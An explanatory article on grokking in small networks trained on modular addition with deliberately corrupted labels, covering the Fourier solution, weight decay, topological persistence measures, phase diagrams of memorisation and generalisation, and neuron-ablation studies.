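# Label corruption in grokking experiments: why some small networks keep memorising past the training budget

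## What is grokking, and how are labels corrupted to study it?

Grokking is when a neural network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The network first reproduces every answer in its training set while failing on questions outside it, and this continues for thousands of training steps. Then, often abruptly, it begins to answer the unseen questions correctly. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported the effect in a 2022 paper on small networks and artificial puzzles. Much of the later research has also used such puzzles, because the experimenter knows the correct rule in advance and the networks are small enough to analyse in detail.

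Researchers also deliberately give the network wrong answers for some of its training examples. Some networks still find the rule, while others are still memorising when the experimenter ends the run. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, saw both outcomes in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It generalised when a tenth of its labels were scrambled, but did not generalise within the allotted time when a fifth were scrambled.

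### A table with most of its entries missing

The usual puzzle is modular addition: given two whole numbers a and b, predict (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing their sum by p. Clocks work this way, as Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, point out: five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Both inputs run from 0 to p − 1, so every possible question fits into a square table with p² entries. For p = 5 the whole task looks like this:

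| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The number in a cell is that pair's label. The experimenter picks cells at random for training and holds back the rest as a test set. The share picked for training is the training fraction, α. The network's task is to complete the table from the training cells. It receives the inputs as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in them indicates that 3 comes after 2, and a network that has only memorised the training cells has no basis for filling in the others.

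A network can fill in the blanks only because this table has a pattern. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, counts p to the power p² possible tables, which is already about 3 × 10¹⁷ for p = 5. Nearly all of them are random arrangements of numbers that no network could complete from some of the entries.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. One step is one adjustment, which the training program computes from the network's errors on a batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In full-batch training every step uses all the examples, so one step is one epoch, but with smaller batches an epoch takes several steps. The number of times each example is used therefore depends on the batch size as well as the training budget, which is the number of steps fixed in advance. Tang and colleagues used batches of 512 and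 a budget of 60,000 steps. Their largest transformer runs had about 11,600 training examples, so an epoch took roughly 23 steps and each example came up about 2,600 times. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, ran 200,000 full-batch epochs, so each example came up 200,000 times.

### A clean run

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give what has become the standard example in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. With p = 113, they trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, all correctly labelled, for 40,000 full-batch epochs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and the memorising phase was over by about epoch 1,400. For the next 8,000 epochs, accuracy barely changed, staying perfect on the training set and low on the test set. Around epoch 10,000, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

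Nanda and colleagues measured the network's internal computations and found that the general rule developed gradually during the 8,000-epoch plateau. Test accuracy jumped later, while training was removing what the network had memorised.

A network can score somewhat above chance on the test set without having learned the rule for modular addition. Since a + b = b + a, a network that treats its two inputs alike will answer a held-out pair correctly once it has memorised the same pair in reverse order. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a two-layer network. By the end of memorisation, the network had mastered the held-out pairs whose reverse was in the training data, but it failed on pairs that were new in both orders.

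### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues then worked out which rule their transformer had learned. The network places the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, like hours on a clock face, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the sequence winds around the circle. Adding b to a then means rotating a's position by b's angle. This rotation also takes the remainder after division by p, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

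For example, when p = 5, the correct answer to 3 + 4 is 2. At frequency 1, successive numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. At frequency 2, the spacing is 144°, so 3 is at 72° and 4 is at 216°. Their sum, 288°, is again the position of 2.

To turn an angle into an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The score is 1 when c sits exactly at the rotated position and lower everywhere else. The network then adds up the scores from its different circles:

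| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Either circle alone would rank the right answer first by a margin of 0.69. Using both widens the margin to 2.5, because a wrong candidate that scores well on one circle scores badly on the other.

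This matters much more for large p. With p = 113 and only the frequency-1 circle, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

A network has no built-in operation for adding angles, so it stores sines and cosines and combines them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. In a simpler network with one hidden layer, squaring can supply the necessary products, and Gromov wrote down explicit cosine weights that solve the task this way. Ordinary training produces weights close to these. In a network with p = 23 and 512 hidden neurons (computing units), he and colleagues found that each neuron used a single frequency and that all 11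 possible frequencies were present across the network. Researchers call this the Fourier solution, after the mathematics of splitting a signal into waves.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the transformer relies on its periodic-looking weights, which could have been a by-product of something else, by removing frequencies from its output. Removing any one of the five key frequencies sharply increased the error, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the transformer uses the circles to compute its answers, at least in this network.

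### Weight decay

Most of these experiments use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, alongside the usual corrections to reduce error. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues, the pull is 0.1% per step, so a weight that the corrections don't maintain halves in about 700 steps. This favours solutions with small weights, and the Fourier rule needs smaller weights than memorising several thousand separate answers. Whether grokking requires weight decay depends on the set-up. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (the general name for such restraints), while Gromov obtained grokking in a two-layer network with no explicit regularisation. The amount of decay also matters, especially when some labels are wrong. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature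 Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network with 10% of its labels randomised. Without decay, the network memorised all the training data and scored about zero on the test. With a decay coefficient of 0.0001, it fit the random labels and also generalised; at 0.0005, it generalised and ignored the random labels; and at 0.001, training failed to converge.

### Why anyone would train on wrong answers

Researchers in image recognition were deliberately corrupting labels before grokking was studied. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on a standard collection of pictures in ten categories, with all the training labels replaced by random ones. Although the labels now had no relation to the pictures, one network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. It scored 9.78% on the test pictures, about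 what guessing would give. Training took only modestly longer than with true labels. Weight decay did not prevent most of the networks from fitting the random labels, although one, AlexNet, failed to converge on them with weight decay.

Perfect training accuracy therefore does not show that a network has learned a rule. Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments in which they corrupted only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, but their test error rose steadily towards chance as more labels were corrupted, which suggests that they learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the rest.

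*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) later reported that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise, and that regularisation can hinder memorisation without much impairing the learning of real patterns. The order seems to differ in modular addition, where Liu and Lu found that their networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the correct ones.

Researchers also disagree about the theory. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows that much simpler models can also fit noise and still generalise on structured data. He attributes this to a soft preference for simple solutions and argues that decades-old mathematical bounds already cover it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reply to this general line of explanation that they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of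 an individual fitted model to good performance on new data. The dispute is less pressing for modular addition, because researchers can inspect the network and look for the circles.

### Three ways to corrupt a label

Every procedure randomly selects a fraction ξ of the training examples, called the corruption fraction. (Liu and Lu call it α, which most others use for the training fraction.) The procedures differ in what they do to the labels of these examples.

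Tang and colleagues permute the labels, shuffling them at random among the chosen examples. This breaks the link between question and answer but preserves the number of times each answer occurs in the training set. If 59 training examples carried the label 17 before the shuffle, 59 carry it afterwards. Roughly one in p of the shuffled examples gets a correct label back by chance.

In *To Grok or not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) instead draw each new label uniformly from all p answers, a procedure known as symmetric label noise. The frequencies of the answers then stay balanced only on average. About one redraw in p gives the true answer, so the share of labels that are actually wrong is a little below ξ. Zhang and colleagues also redrew uniformly, and with their ten picture categories a nominal corruption of 50% leaves about 45% of the labels wrong. With p around 100 or 200,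 the gap between nominal and actual corruption is very small.

Liu and Lu exclude the true answer from the draw, so every corrupted label is wrong and ξ is exactly the share of wrong labels. The answers are still balanced on average, because all wrong answers are equally likely.

In all of these procedures, the corrupted labels stay fixed for the whole run, so the network can memorise them. The test labels are never corrupted, so test accuracy always measures how often the network gives the true sum.

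Tang and colleagues trained a transformer with p = 197, so the full table has 197² = 38,809 pairs. A training fraction of 0.3 gives about 11,643 training examples and leaves about 27,000 pairs for testing. At ξ = 0.2, about 2,329 training labels are shuffled, and roughly 12 of them, one in 197, are still correct by chance. The training set then has about 9,326 correct labels, or 24% of the whole table, and about 2,317 wrong ones. Tang and colleagues also trained the same transformer on clean labels at training fractions of 0.20 and 0.25, which provides uncorrupted comparisons on either side of 24%.

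## What happened when a small transformer was trained on permuted labels?

Tang and colleagues trained the transformer that generalised at 10% corruption but not at 20% as part of a control experiment in a paper about the geometry of grokking. They wanted to know whether a certain shape inside the network accompanies generalisation or appears in any network that trains for long enough. Shuffling the labels gave them networks that trained for just as long without generalising.

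In these runs, Tang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 30% of the table. They used AdamW, a standard training algorithm, with a learning rate (which scales every adjustment to the weights) of 0.003 and a weight decay of 0.1. AdamW multiplies the two numbers, so weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.03% per step, about a third of the rate in Nanda and colleagues' experiments.

With clean labels and p = 197, the transformer generalised after around 15,000 to 20,000 steps. When Tang and colleagues reduced the training fraction from 0.3 to 0.2, it needed 35,000 to 45,000 steps. The 60,000-step budget was therefore more than enough for clean labels, even with the smaller training set.

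Test accuracy still rose when Tang and colleagues shuffled 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the labels. At 20% and above, the network ended the run with high training accuracy but poor accuracy on unseen pairs, which they call a memorisation-dominated regime. They claim only that the network did not generalise within the training window, and they report no results from longer training. They also tested no corruption level between 10% and 20%, so the limit for this budget could lie anywhere in that range.

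Shuffling also removes correct labels, which would slow the network down even if the wrong labels did no harm. That loss looks too small to explain the failure. At 20% corruption, the training set still had correct labels for 24% of the table, compared with 20% in the clean runs at a training fraction of 0.2. If a wrong label were no worse than a missing one, the corrupted runs should have generalised sooner than those clean runs, and so before about step 45,000. Counting epochs gives the same expectation, since the corrupted runs went through their training set about 2,600 times by the end of the budget, about as many as the clean runs had by step 40,000. The wrong labels therefore seem to have done some harm themselves, at least by slowing the network down.

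This comparison assumes that the corrupted runs also used p = 197. Tang and colleagues trained clean transformers with p = 113, 149 and 197, but they don't state which modulus they used for the corrupted runs. The share of the table with correct labels would be 24% whatever the modulus, but the amount of training per example would differ a lot. With p = 113, the network would have had only about 3,100 correct labels, a third as many as with p = 197, and would have trained on each example about 8,000 times. Timings from the clean runs may not carry over from one modulus to another.

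### Loops in a cloud of numbers

Tang and colleagues were looking for a circle. A transformer represents each number from 0 to p − 1 by a list of coordinates, called its embedding, so the embeddings form a cloud of p points in a high-dimensional space. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, saw the circle of the Fourier solution directly in a much larger transformer with 48 layers, which they trained on subtraction modulo 97. When they projected the embeddings down to two and three dimensions, the points were disordered at step 1,000 and had formed a ring by step 10,000.

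A projection like this discards most of the dimensions, and the reader has to judge by eye whether the points form a loop. Persistent homology finds loops without projecting the points, using only the distances between them. It links every pair of points closer together than some threshold and fills in every triangle whose three sides are all linked, while gradually raising the threshold from zero. A loop forms when the links close into a ring around a hole, and it disappears when filled triangles cover the hole. The loop's persistence is the difference between the thresholds at which it forms and disappears. Accidental loops in a random cloud of points tend to disappear soon after they form, while a large ring lasts longer.

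For p = 5, with the five numbers evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the procedure goes like this:

| Threshold | Linked pairs | Separate pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.18 | None | 5 | 0 |
| 1.18 to 1.90 | Each number and its two neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| Above 1.90 | All pairs | 1 | 0 |

The loop has a persistence of about 0.73. With 197 numbers on the same circle, neighbours are much closer together, so the loop closes at a threshold of 0.03. It lasts until 1.74, which gives a persistence of 1.71.

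Tang and colleagues tracked four quantities during training. For loops (H₁), they recorded the persistence of the longest-lasting loop and the total persistence of all loops. The other two quantities describe separate pieces (H₀), which join one by one as the threshold rises. Each join closes a gap, and they recorded the width of the widest gap and the total width of all the gaps.

In the clean transformer runs, both loop measures rose sharply when the network generalised. One long-lasting loop came to dominate, and the smaller loops became more structured. Tang and colleagues also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, a task with no circular pattern. On that task, the longest loop grew slowly and noisily without a jump, and the total peaked early and then declined. This fits the idea that the sharp rise comes from the circular structure of modular addition.

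A long loop doesn't prove that the network has learned the rule, because persistent homology doesn't depend on which point belongs to which number. Scrambling the numbers around the circle would leave the loop unchanged, but adding angles would no longer give the right sums. Checking the order requires something like the frequency tests of Nanda and colleagues.

Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* that uniformly enlarging a cloud also increases its persistence, without changing its shape. One of their results seems to contradict Tang and colleagues. In twelve runs of two-layer transformers on modular addition and multiplication, total loop persistence fell across the grokking transition in ten and rose slightly in two.

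The two groups measured different point clouds, which could explain their disagreement. Sun and colleagues used the network's internal activity on 300 test questions, so each point stood for a pair of numbers, whereas each point in an embedding cloud stands for a single number. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that this difference can matter because, in the first layer after a transformer's attention step, the pairs belonging to one frequency form a filled disc, which has no loop, even though the single numbers lie on a circle.

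A change in scale also probably doesn't fully explain what Tang and colleagues saw in the transformer's embeddings. When the network generalised, the gaps between points shrank while the longest loop became more persistent. Rescaling the whole cloud of points would have made both measures increase or both decrease.

### Correlations that disappear at 20%

To compare these shapes with performance, Tang and colleagues calculated rank correlations. This means putting the moments in a run in order of test accuracy, then in order of persistence, and comparing the two orders. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the averages for the transformer's embeddings:

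| Measure | Clean | 5% shuffled | 10% shuffled | 20% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest loop | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| All loops | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Widest gap | −0.78 | −0.84 | −0.86 | −0.10 |
| All gaps | −0.75 | −0.87 | −0.91 | −0.20 |

The longest loop and both gap measures follow test accuracy closely up to 10% corruption, but at 20% the correlation almost disappears. The same happened in the network's other two sets of representations, where no correlation at 20% exceeded 0.14 in absolute value. Tang and colleagues conclude that the shapes accompany generalisation, and that long training and a low training error do not produce them.

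The total over all loops is a less reliable indicator. Its average correlation in the embeddings had already dropped to 0.14 at 10% corruption, although the network generalised at that level. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so the correlation was not necessarily weak in every run.

The near-zero correlations at 20% are weak evidence that the failed networks had no circular structure. A rank correlation is informative only if both quantities vary by more than noise. If test accuracy stayed between 3% and 4% for a whole run while a circle slowly formed in the embeddings, the accuracy ranking would mostly reflect noise, and the correlation would be close to zero even though the circle was growing.

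The clean runs may have a milder form of the same problem. Their gap correlations are weaker than those at 10% corruption (−0.75 against −0.91 for all gaps), although the clean task is easier. If a network generalises a third of the way through the run, it spends most of the remaining time near 100% accuracy, where the order is again close to arbitrary. A corrupted run that generalises later would have more of its measurements taken while accuracy is still rising.

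Sun and colleagues' image experiments call for similar caution, though they correlated persistence with the amount of label noise across different networks. In one kind of network, that correlation weakened from −0.97 after 10 epochs to −0.23 after 50. Yet epoch 50 was also when they first found that, within each network, training images with wrong labels had higher persistence than those with correct labels.

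### How a circle can be present and hard to detect

The raw persistence curves are better evidence than the correlations because they don't depend on changes in test accuracy. Tang and colleagues plotted them for the embeddings and the first layer. At low corruption, the gaps shrink markedly and a dominant loop emerges. As corruption increases, both these changes and generalisation weaken. After 60,000 steps, the networks at 20% corruption seem to have lacked the prominent loop found in the successful ones.

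They could still have contained a small circle. Take the 197 numbers on a circle of radius 1 again, and suppose that the network also gives each number some coordinates of its own, as it might if it were storing facts about individual numbers. Suppose too that these extra coordinates alone would put any two numbers a distance D apart. By Pythagoras, two numbers at a distance c on the circle are now √(c² + D²) apart. The nearest pairs are still the nearest and the farthest are still the farthest, so the loop forms and fills in the same way as before. The thresholds at which it does so, however, have moved closer together:

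| D | Loop forms at | Loop disappears at | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.15 | 0.15 |

The circle is equally perfect in all three rows, but its persistence in the last row is less than a tenth of that in the first, so it would be hard to distinguish from accidental loops. From the bottom row to the top, the gaps between points shrink and the loop lasts longer, the same two changes that Tang and colleagues saw at generalisation. The measurements may therefore reflect the removal of memorised content as much as the construction of the circle.

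Some direct evidence suggests that circular structure can grow without generalisation. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with clean labels. In all seven runs that had not generalised within the budget of 25,000 steps, the embeddings had still become more concentrated on particular frequencies. This doesn't establish that the same happened in the networks Tang and colleagues trained on corrupted labels, but it does make poor test accuracy a bad reason to assume that it didn't.

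### Accuracy changes first, shape later

Tang and colleagues also examined whether accuracy or shape changed first. They calculated the change in test accuracy and in each persistence measure from one measurement to the next, then shifted one series in time against the other to find the best match. In every transformer run that generalised, the two matched best when the change in shape came about 1,000 steps after the change in accuracy. They suggest that the network first finds a way to produce the right answers and then reorganises its representations into a more compact form.

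That account is hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the rule develops gradually before test accuracy jumps. The method may explain part of the conflict, because matching two series of changes mostly aligns the moments when each is changing fastest and gives little information about when either began.

Mehendale and Chopra measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a table of weights uses, in one of the transformer's internal layers. It fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, close to the lag that Tang and colleagues found. But it had begun falling about 1,900 steps before that point, when test accuracy averaged around 34%. Mehendale and Chopra then tested whether low rank causes generalisation by imposing it from the start. This didn't speed up grokking, and when they limited the rank of the embeddings, 15 of 20 runs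 failed to grok. They conclude that the fall in rank is a sign of grokking and not its cause.

The length of the lag also varies enormously between set-ups. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the effective rank of the embeddings took about 20,000 steps to settle after generalisation, compared with the 1,000 steps reported by Tang and colleagues. The two figures come from different networks, tasks and definitions of lag, so Truong only hypothesises that they reflect separate events. In another experiment, Truong changed a transformer only by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network. The share of the compression completed by the time of generalisation dropped from 87% to 25%. The 1,000-step figure is therefore best read as specific to one architecture and one way of measuring.

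The order of events isn't strong evidence of causation either. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) studied a signal that often comes before generalisation, in which hidden units begin to share the same frequency or a similar mathematical pattern. An earlier version of the paper presented this signal as a causal precursor of grokking. Sivasankar withdrew that claim, partly because memorisation also came before generalisation in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider average margin than the signal did. An event that comes before or after generalisation in every run may have no special connection with it.

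If the loop becomes prominent only after test accuracy has risen, an experimenter can't use its absence from a failed run to judge whether generalisation was close. At step 60,000, a transformer that would have generalised at step 65,000 could look much the same as one that never would have.

### The same test on a simpler network

Tang and colleagues repeated the shuffling experiment with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of stacked layers without the transformer's attention mechanism. They trained it on 20% of the table and shuffled up to 100% of the labels. At 50% corruption, only about a tenth of the table had correct labels in the training set, less than half the share in the transformer runs that failed. These are the average correlations between the longest loop and test accuracy in each layer:

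| Layer | Clean | 10% shuffled | 20% shuffled | 50% shuffled | 100% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Hidden layer 1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Hidden layer 2 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.56 | −0.05 |

The two deeper layers still showed a clear relationship at 50% corruption. In the third hidden layer, all four measures had correlations between 0.51 and 0.72 in absolute value. When every label was shuffled, there was no rule left to learn and the relationship disappeared.

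A rank correlation needs test accuracy to vary, so these values suggest that the MLP's test accuracy was still changing along with its internal shape at 50% corruption. They don't measure how high that accuracy rose. Tang and colleagues describe the network as in an intermediate regime, where a circular structure was emerging but had not stabilised.

The MLP differed from the transformer in some details. Its shape changed at about the same time as its accuracy, with no measurable lag. In its third hidden layer, total loop persistence fell during generalisation (from about 15 to between 8 and 10 with p = 149), while the longest loop grew. This is another reason not to expect every loop measure to rise in every layer.

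The choice of layer also affects the conclusion. At 20% corruption, the correlation in the MLP's embeddings is 0.01, so an experimenter who looked only there would have reported that the signal had vanished. The choice of layer can't explain the transformer's correlation two layers before the output, since Tang and colleagues found almost nothing at 20% in any layer they measured.

In one paper, 20% label corruption removed the relationship throughout one network but left it largely intact in the deeper layers of another. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the MLP also trained on a smaller share of the table.

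## What outcomes are possible besides generalising or memorising?

The multilayer perceptron that Tang and colleagues trained on half-shuffled labels had neither clearly generalised nor simply memorised. Such a network is hard to classify partly because answering unseen pairs correctly is separate from reproducing the wrong labels in the training set. A network can do both, neither, or only one.

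Doshi and colleagues had mapped the combinations three years earlier. They trained a two-layer MLP with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. Each neuron adds a weight for a to a weight for b and squares the result. Gromov had written down exact weights for this kind of network. Training reduced a squared-error loss, which sums the squared differences between the network's outputs and their targets (1 for the labelled answer and 0 for the other 96). Every run lasted 2,000 full-batch steps of AdamW at a learning rate of 0.01. For each type and strength of regularisation, they tried all 323 combinations of 17 training fractions (0.1 to 0.9) and 19 corruption fractions (0 to 0.9).

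### Six outcomes

They then sorted the networks by their final accuracy on the test set and on the training set, counting wrong labels as the expected answers in the latter:

| Outcome | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | The same at ξ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 90% or more | 90% or more | 90% or more |
| Partial inversion | 90% or more | Below 90%, but at least 100(1.05 − ξ)% | 70% to 90% |
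| Full inversion | 90% or more | Below 100(1.05 − ξ)% | Below 70% |
| Memorisation | Below 90% | 90% or more | 90% or more |
| Forgetting | Below 90% | Below 90% | Below 90% |
| Confusion | Below 90% | Below 90% | Below 90% |

In coexistence, the network fits the wrong labels and still generalises. In inversion, its test accuracy is higher than its training accuracy. Forgetting and confusion look the same at the end of a run, so Doshi and colleagues used the training curves to tell them apart. A forgetting network generalised and then lost the ability as its weights shrank, while a confused network never performed well.

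With 35% label corruption, a training accuracy of 65% can be the best result, though it would normally be a poor one. A training fraction of 0.5 gives 4,704 training examples. Doshi and colleagues redrew the labels of about 1,646 of them, and about 17 of those got the true answer back by chance. A network that always gives the true sum therefore matches about 3,075 of its training labels, or 65.4%. The other 1,629 labels are wrong, and the network would have to memorise all of them to score 100%.

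Training accuracy alone can't establish this, since a network that had memorised two thirds of its labels and learned nothing else would also score about 65%. The near-perfect test accuracy rules that out. The threshold allows five percentage points (1.05 instead of 1) for lucky guesses and random variation.

The thresholds reliably distinguish coexistence from inversion only from about 20% corruption upwards. With 5% or 10% of the labels redrawn, a network that ignores every wrong label still has a training accuracy of at least 90%, so it counts as coexistence even though it has memorised none of them. At 15%, the band for partial inversion has no width.

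The 90% cut-off for test accuracy also hides a lot of variation. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 hidden neurons on 30% of the same table, with 15 random starting points at each corruption level. Average test accuracy fell gradually:

| Corruption | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.98% | 92.7% | 55.2% | 20.7% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

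These networks would all count as memorising under Doshi and colleagues' scheme at 10% corruption or more, if they still fitted their training labels. Yet at 10% they answered more than half of the unseen pairs correctly, about fifty times the rate of guessing. Liu and Lu report a similar case, a transformer that fitted all its training labels, both clean and wrong, and scored 76.8% on the test. It would also count as memorising, although it had clearly learned much of the rule.

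### One network at four strengths of weight decay

With the training fraction at 0.5 and the corruption fraction at 0.35, Doshi and colleagues could move the same network from one outcome to another by changing only the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Outcome | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coexistence | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Partial inversion | Near 100% | Between 70% and 90% |
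| 15 | Full inversion | Near 100% | About 65% |
| 20 | Forgetting | Chance | Chance |

These values are very high. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 5 shrinks each weight by 5% per step, compared with 0.1% in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues.

On wrongly labelled training examples, Doshi and colleagues found that the network's scores for the candidate answers had two peaks, one at the wrong label and one at the true sum. Without weight decay, the peak at the wrong label was higher, so the network gave the memorised answer, but the true sum still scored well above the other 95 candidates. At a weight decay of 5, the two peaks were about equally high, and at 15 the peak at the wrong label had almost disappeared. The rule contributes to the scores in both coexistence and full inversion, so the two outcomes differ less than their training accuracies suggest.

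With a weight decay of 20, the network at first behaved as it did at 15, with test accuracy reaching 100% and training accuracy levelling off near 65%. Both then fell to chance as the weights shrank towards zero. Doshi and colleagues offer only a heuristic explanation. Normally, the corrections from the loss counteract weight decay. In a network that squares its inputs and has already learned the rule, those corrections depend on a higher power of the weights, so they weaken faster than the weights do. They saw forgetting only with this kind of activation function (the operation each neuron applies to its input) and with optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the size of each adjustment. Wang and colleagues also found that excessive decay drove all the weights to zero in a network with a different activation function, although that network's training never converged.

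Other forms of regularisation had similar effects through different mechanisms. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. The rule survives this well because p = 97 allows only 48 frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons can have about ten for each, while memorised answers have no such spare neurons. Moderate dropout therefore favoured inversion, but very high dropout left too few working neurons even to memorise, which caused confusion. Smaller training batches also increased inversion, without any explicit regularisation.

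### Measuring how periodic a neuron is

Doshi and colleagues suspected that, in coexistence, separate groups of neurons were responsible for the rule and for the wrong labels. In Gromov's solution, each neuron's weights follow a regular wave, which memorising neurons have no reason to do. To tell them apart, they used the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which they borrowed from physics:

IPR = Σₖ |ũₖ|⁴ / (Σₖ |ũₖ|²)²

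Here ũₖ is the strength of frequency k in a neuron's list of weights, according to the Fourier transform. The formula works out what share of the total (squared) strength each frequency has, squares the shares and adds them up. If n frequencies have equal shares, the result is 1/n, so the inverse of the ratio is roughly the number of frequencies that participate. The Fourier transform lists each wave twice, at k and at p − k, which gives these values for p = 97:

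| Pattern of weights | Shares | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| One pure wave | Two of 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Two equally strong waves | Four of 1/4 | 0.25 |
| All 48 waves, equally strong | 96 of 1/96 | 0.01 |

Random weights have an IPR of about 0.02, because some frequencies are stronger than others by chance. Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for a, one for b and one for the 97 possible answers, and Doshi and colleagues averaged the IPR over all three.

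In coexistence, the distribution had two humps, one of strongly periodic neurons and one of neurons with a low IPR. As weight decay or dropout increased, neurons moved from the low-IPR hump to the periodic one, and in full inversion the low-IPR hump had almost disappeared. Wang and colleagues later tracked the size of the neurons' weights during training. They found that weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero while a few highly periodic neurons grew. Correctly labelled examples drove almost all of this growth.

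Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output and then multiplies it by a learned factor, led to inversion without removing the non-periodic neurons that form the low hump. The network learned smaller factors for these neurons, so they had little influence on its answers.

A low IPR doesn't prove that a neuron stores wrong labels. Swaroop used a different measure of periodicity and found the same division into two groups in networks trained on clean labels. Switching off the non-periodic neurons in those networks changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. An experimenter has to remove the neurons in each hump to find out what they contribute.

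### Removing neurons one at a time

Doshi and colleagues did this in two experiments on the coexistence network, again at a training fraction of 0.5 and a corruption fraction of 0.35. When they removed neurons in order of increasing IPR, accuracy on the wrong labels fell steadily, while accuracy on the test set and the correctly labelled training examples stayed high. Overall training accuracy settled at around 65%. Removing neurons therefore turned coexistence into full inversion without further training.

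When they instead removed the neurons with the highest IPR first, accuracy fell on both the test set and the correctly labelled training examples, but the network kept reproducing its wrong labels. The two results together are much stronger evidence than either alone. The result of removing low-IPR neurons could otherwise be explained by memorised answers being more fragile than the rule, so that any damage to the network might destroy them first.

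The same removals had different effects in the other networks. In partial inversion, removing the periodic neurons increased accuracy on the wrong labels, because the rule no longer interfered with the memorising neurons. In full inversion, removing the periodic neurons barely increased this accuracy, because few memorising neurons were left.

The division of labour isn't strict, however. Gromov's solution produces unwanted terms along with the right answer, and these cancel exactly only in an infinitely wide network. Doshi and colleagues found that, with little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons also help to cancel those terms. This hardly affects accuracy, which depends only on which candidate has the highest score, but it does affect the loss.

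Liu and Lu give a more serious reason for caution. They studied networks with a different activation function, ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They ranked the neurons and kept the subset that did best on held-out pairs. In sufficiently wide networks, the neurons needed for the rule and those needed for the wrong labels did not overlap, which agrees with Doshi and colleagues. But keeping only the best neurons improved test accuracy much less than filtering the frequencies within all of them. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread across the whole network, including neurons that the selection would discard. IPR also didn't help them select neurons for modular multiplication, where the weights needn't be periodic in the original order of the numbers.

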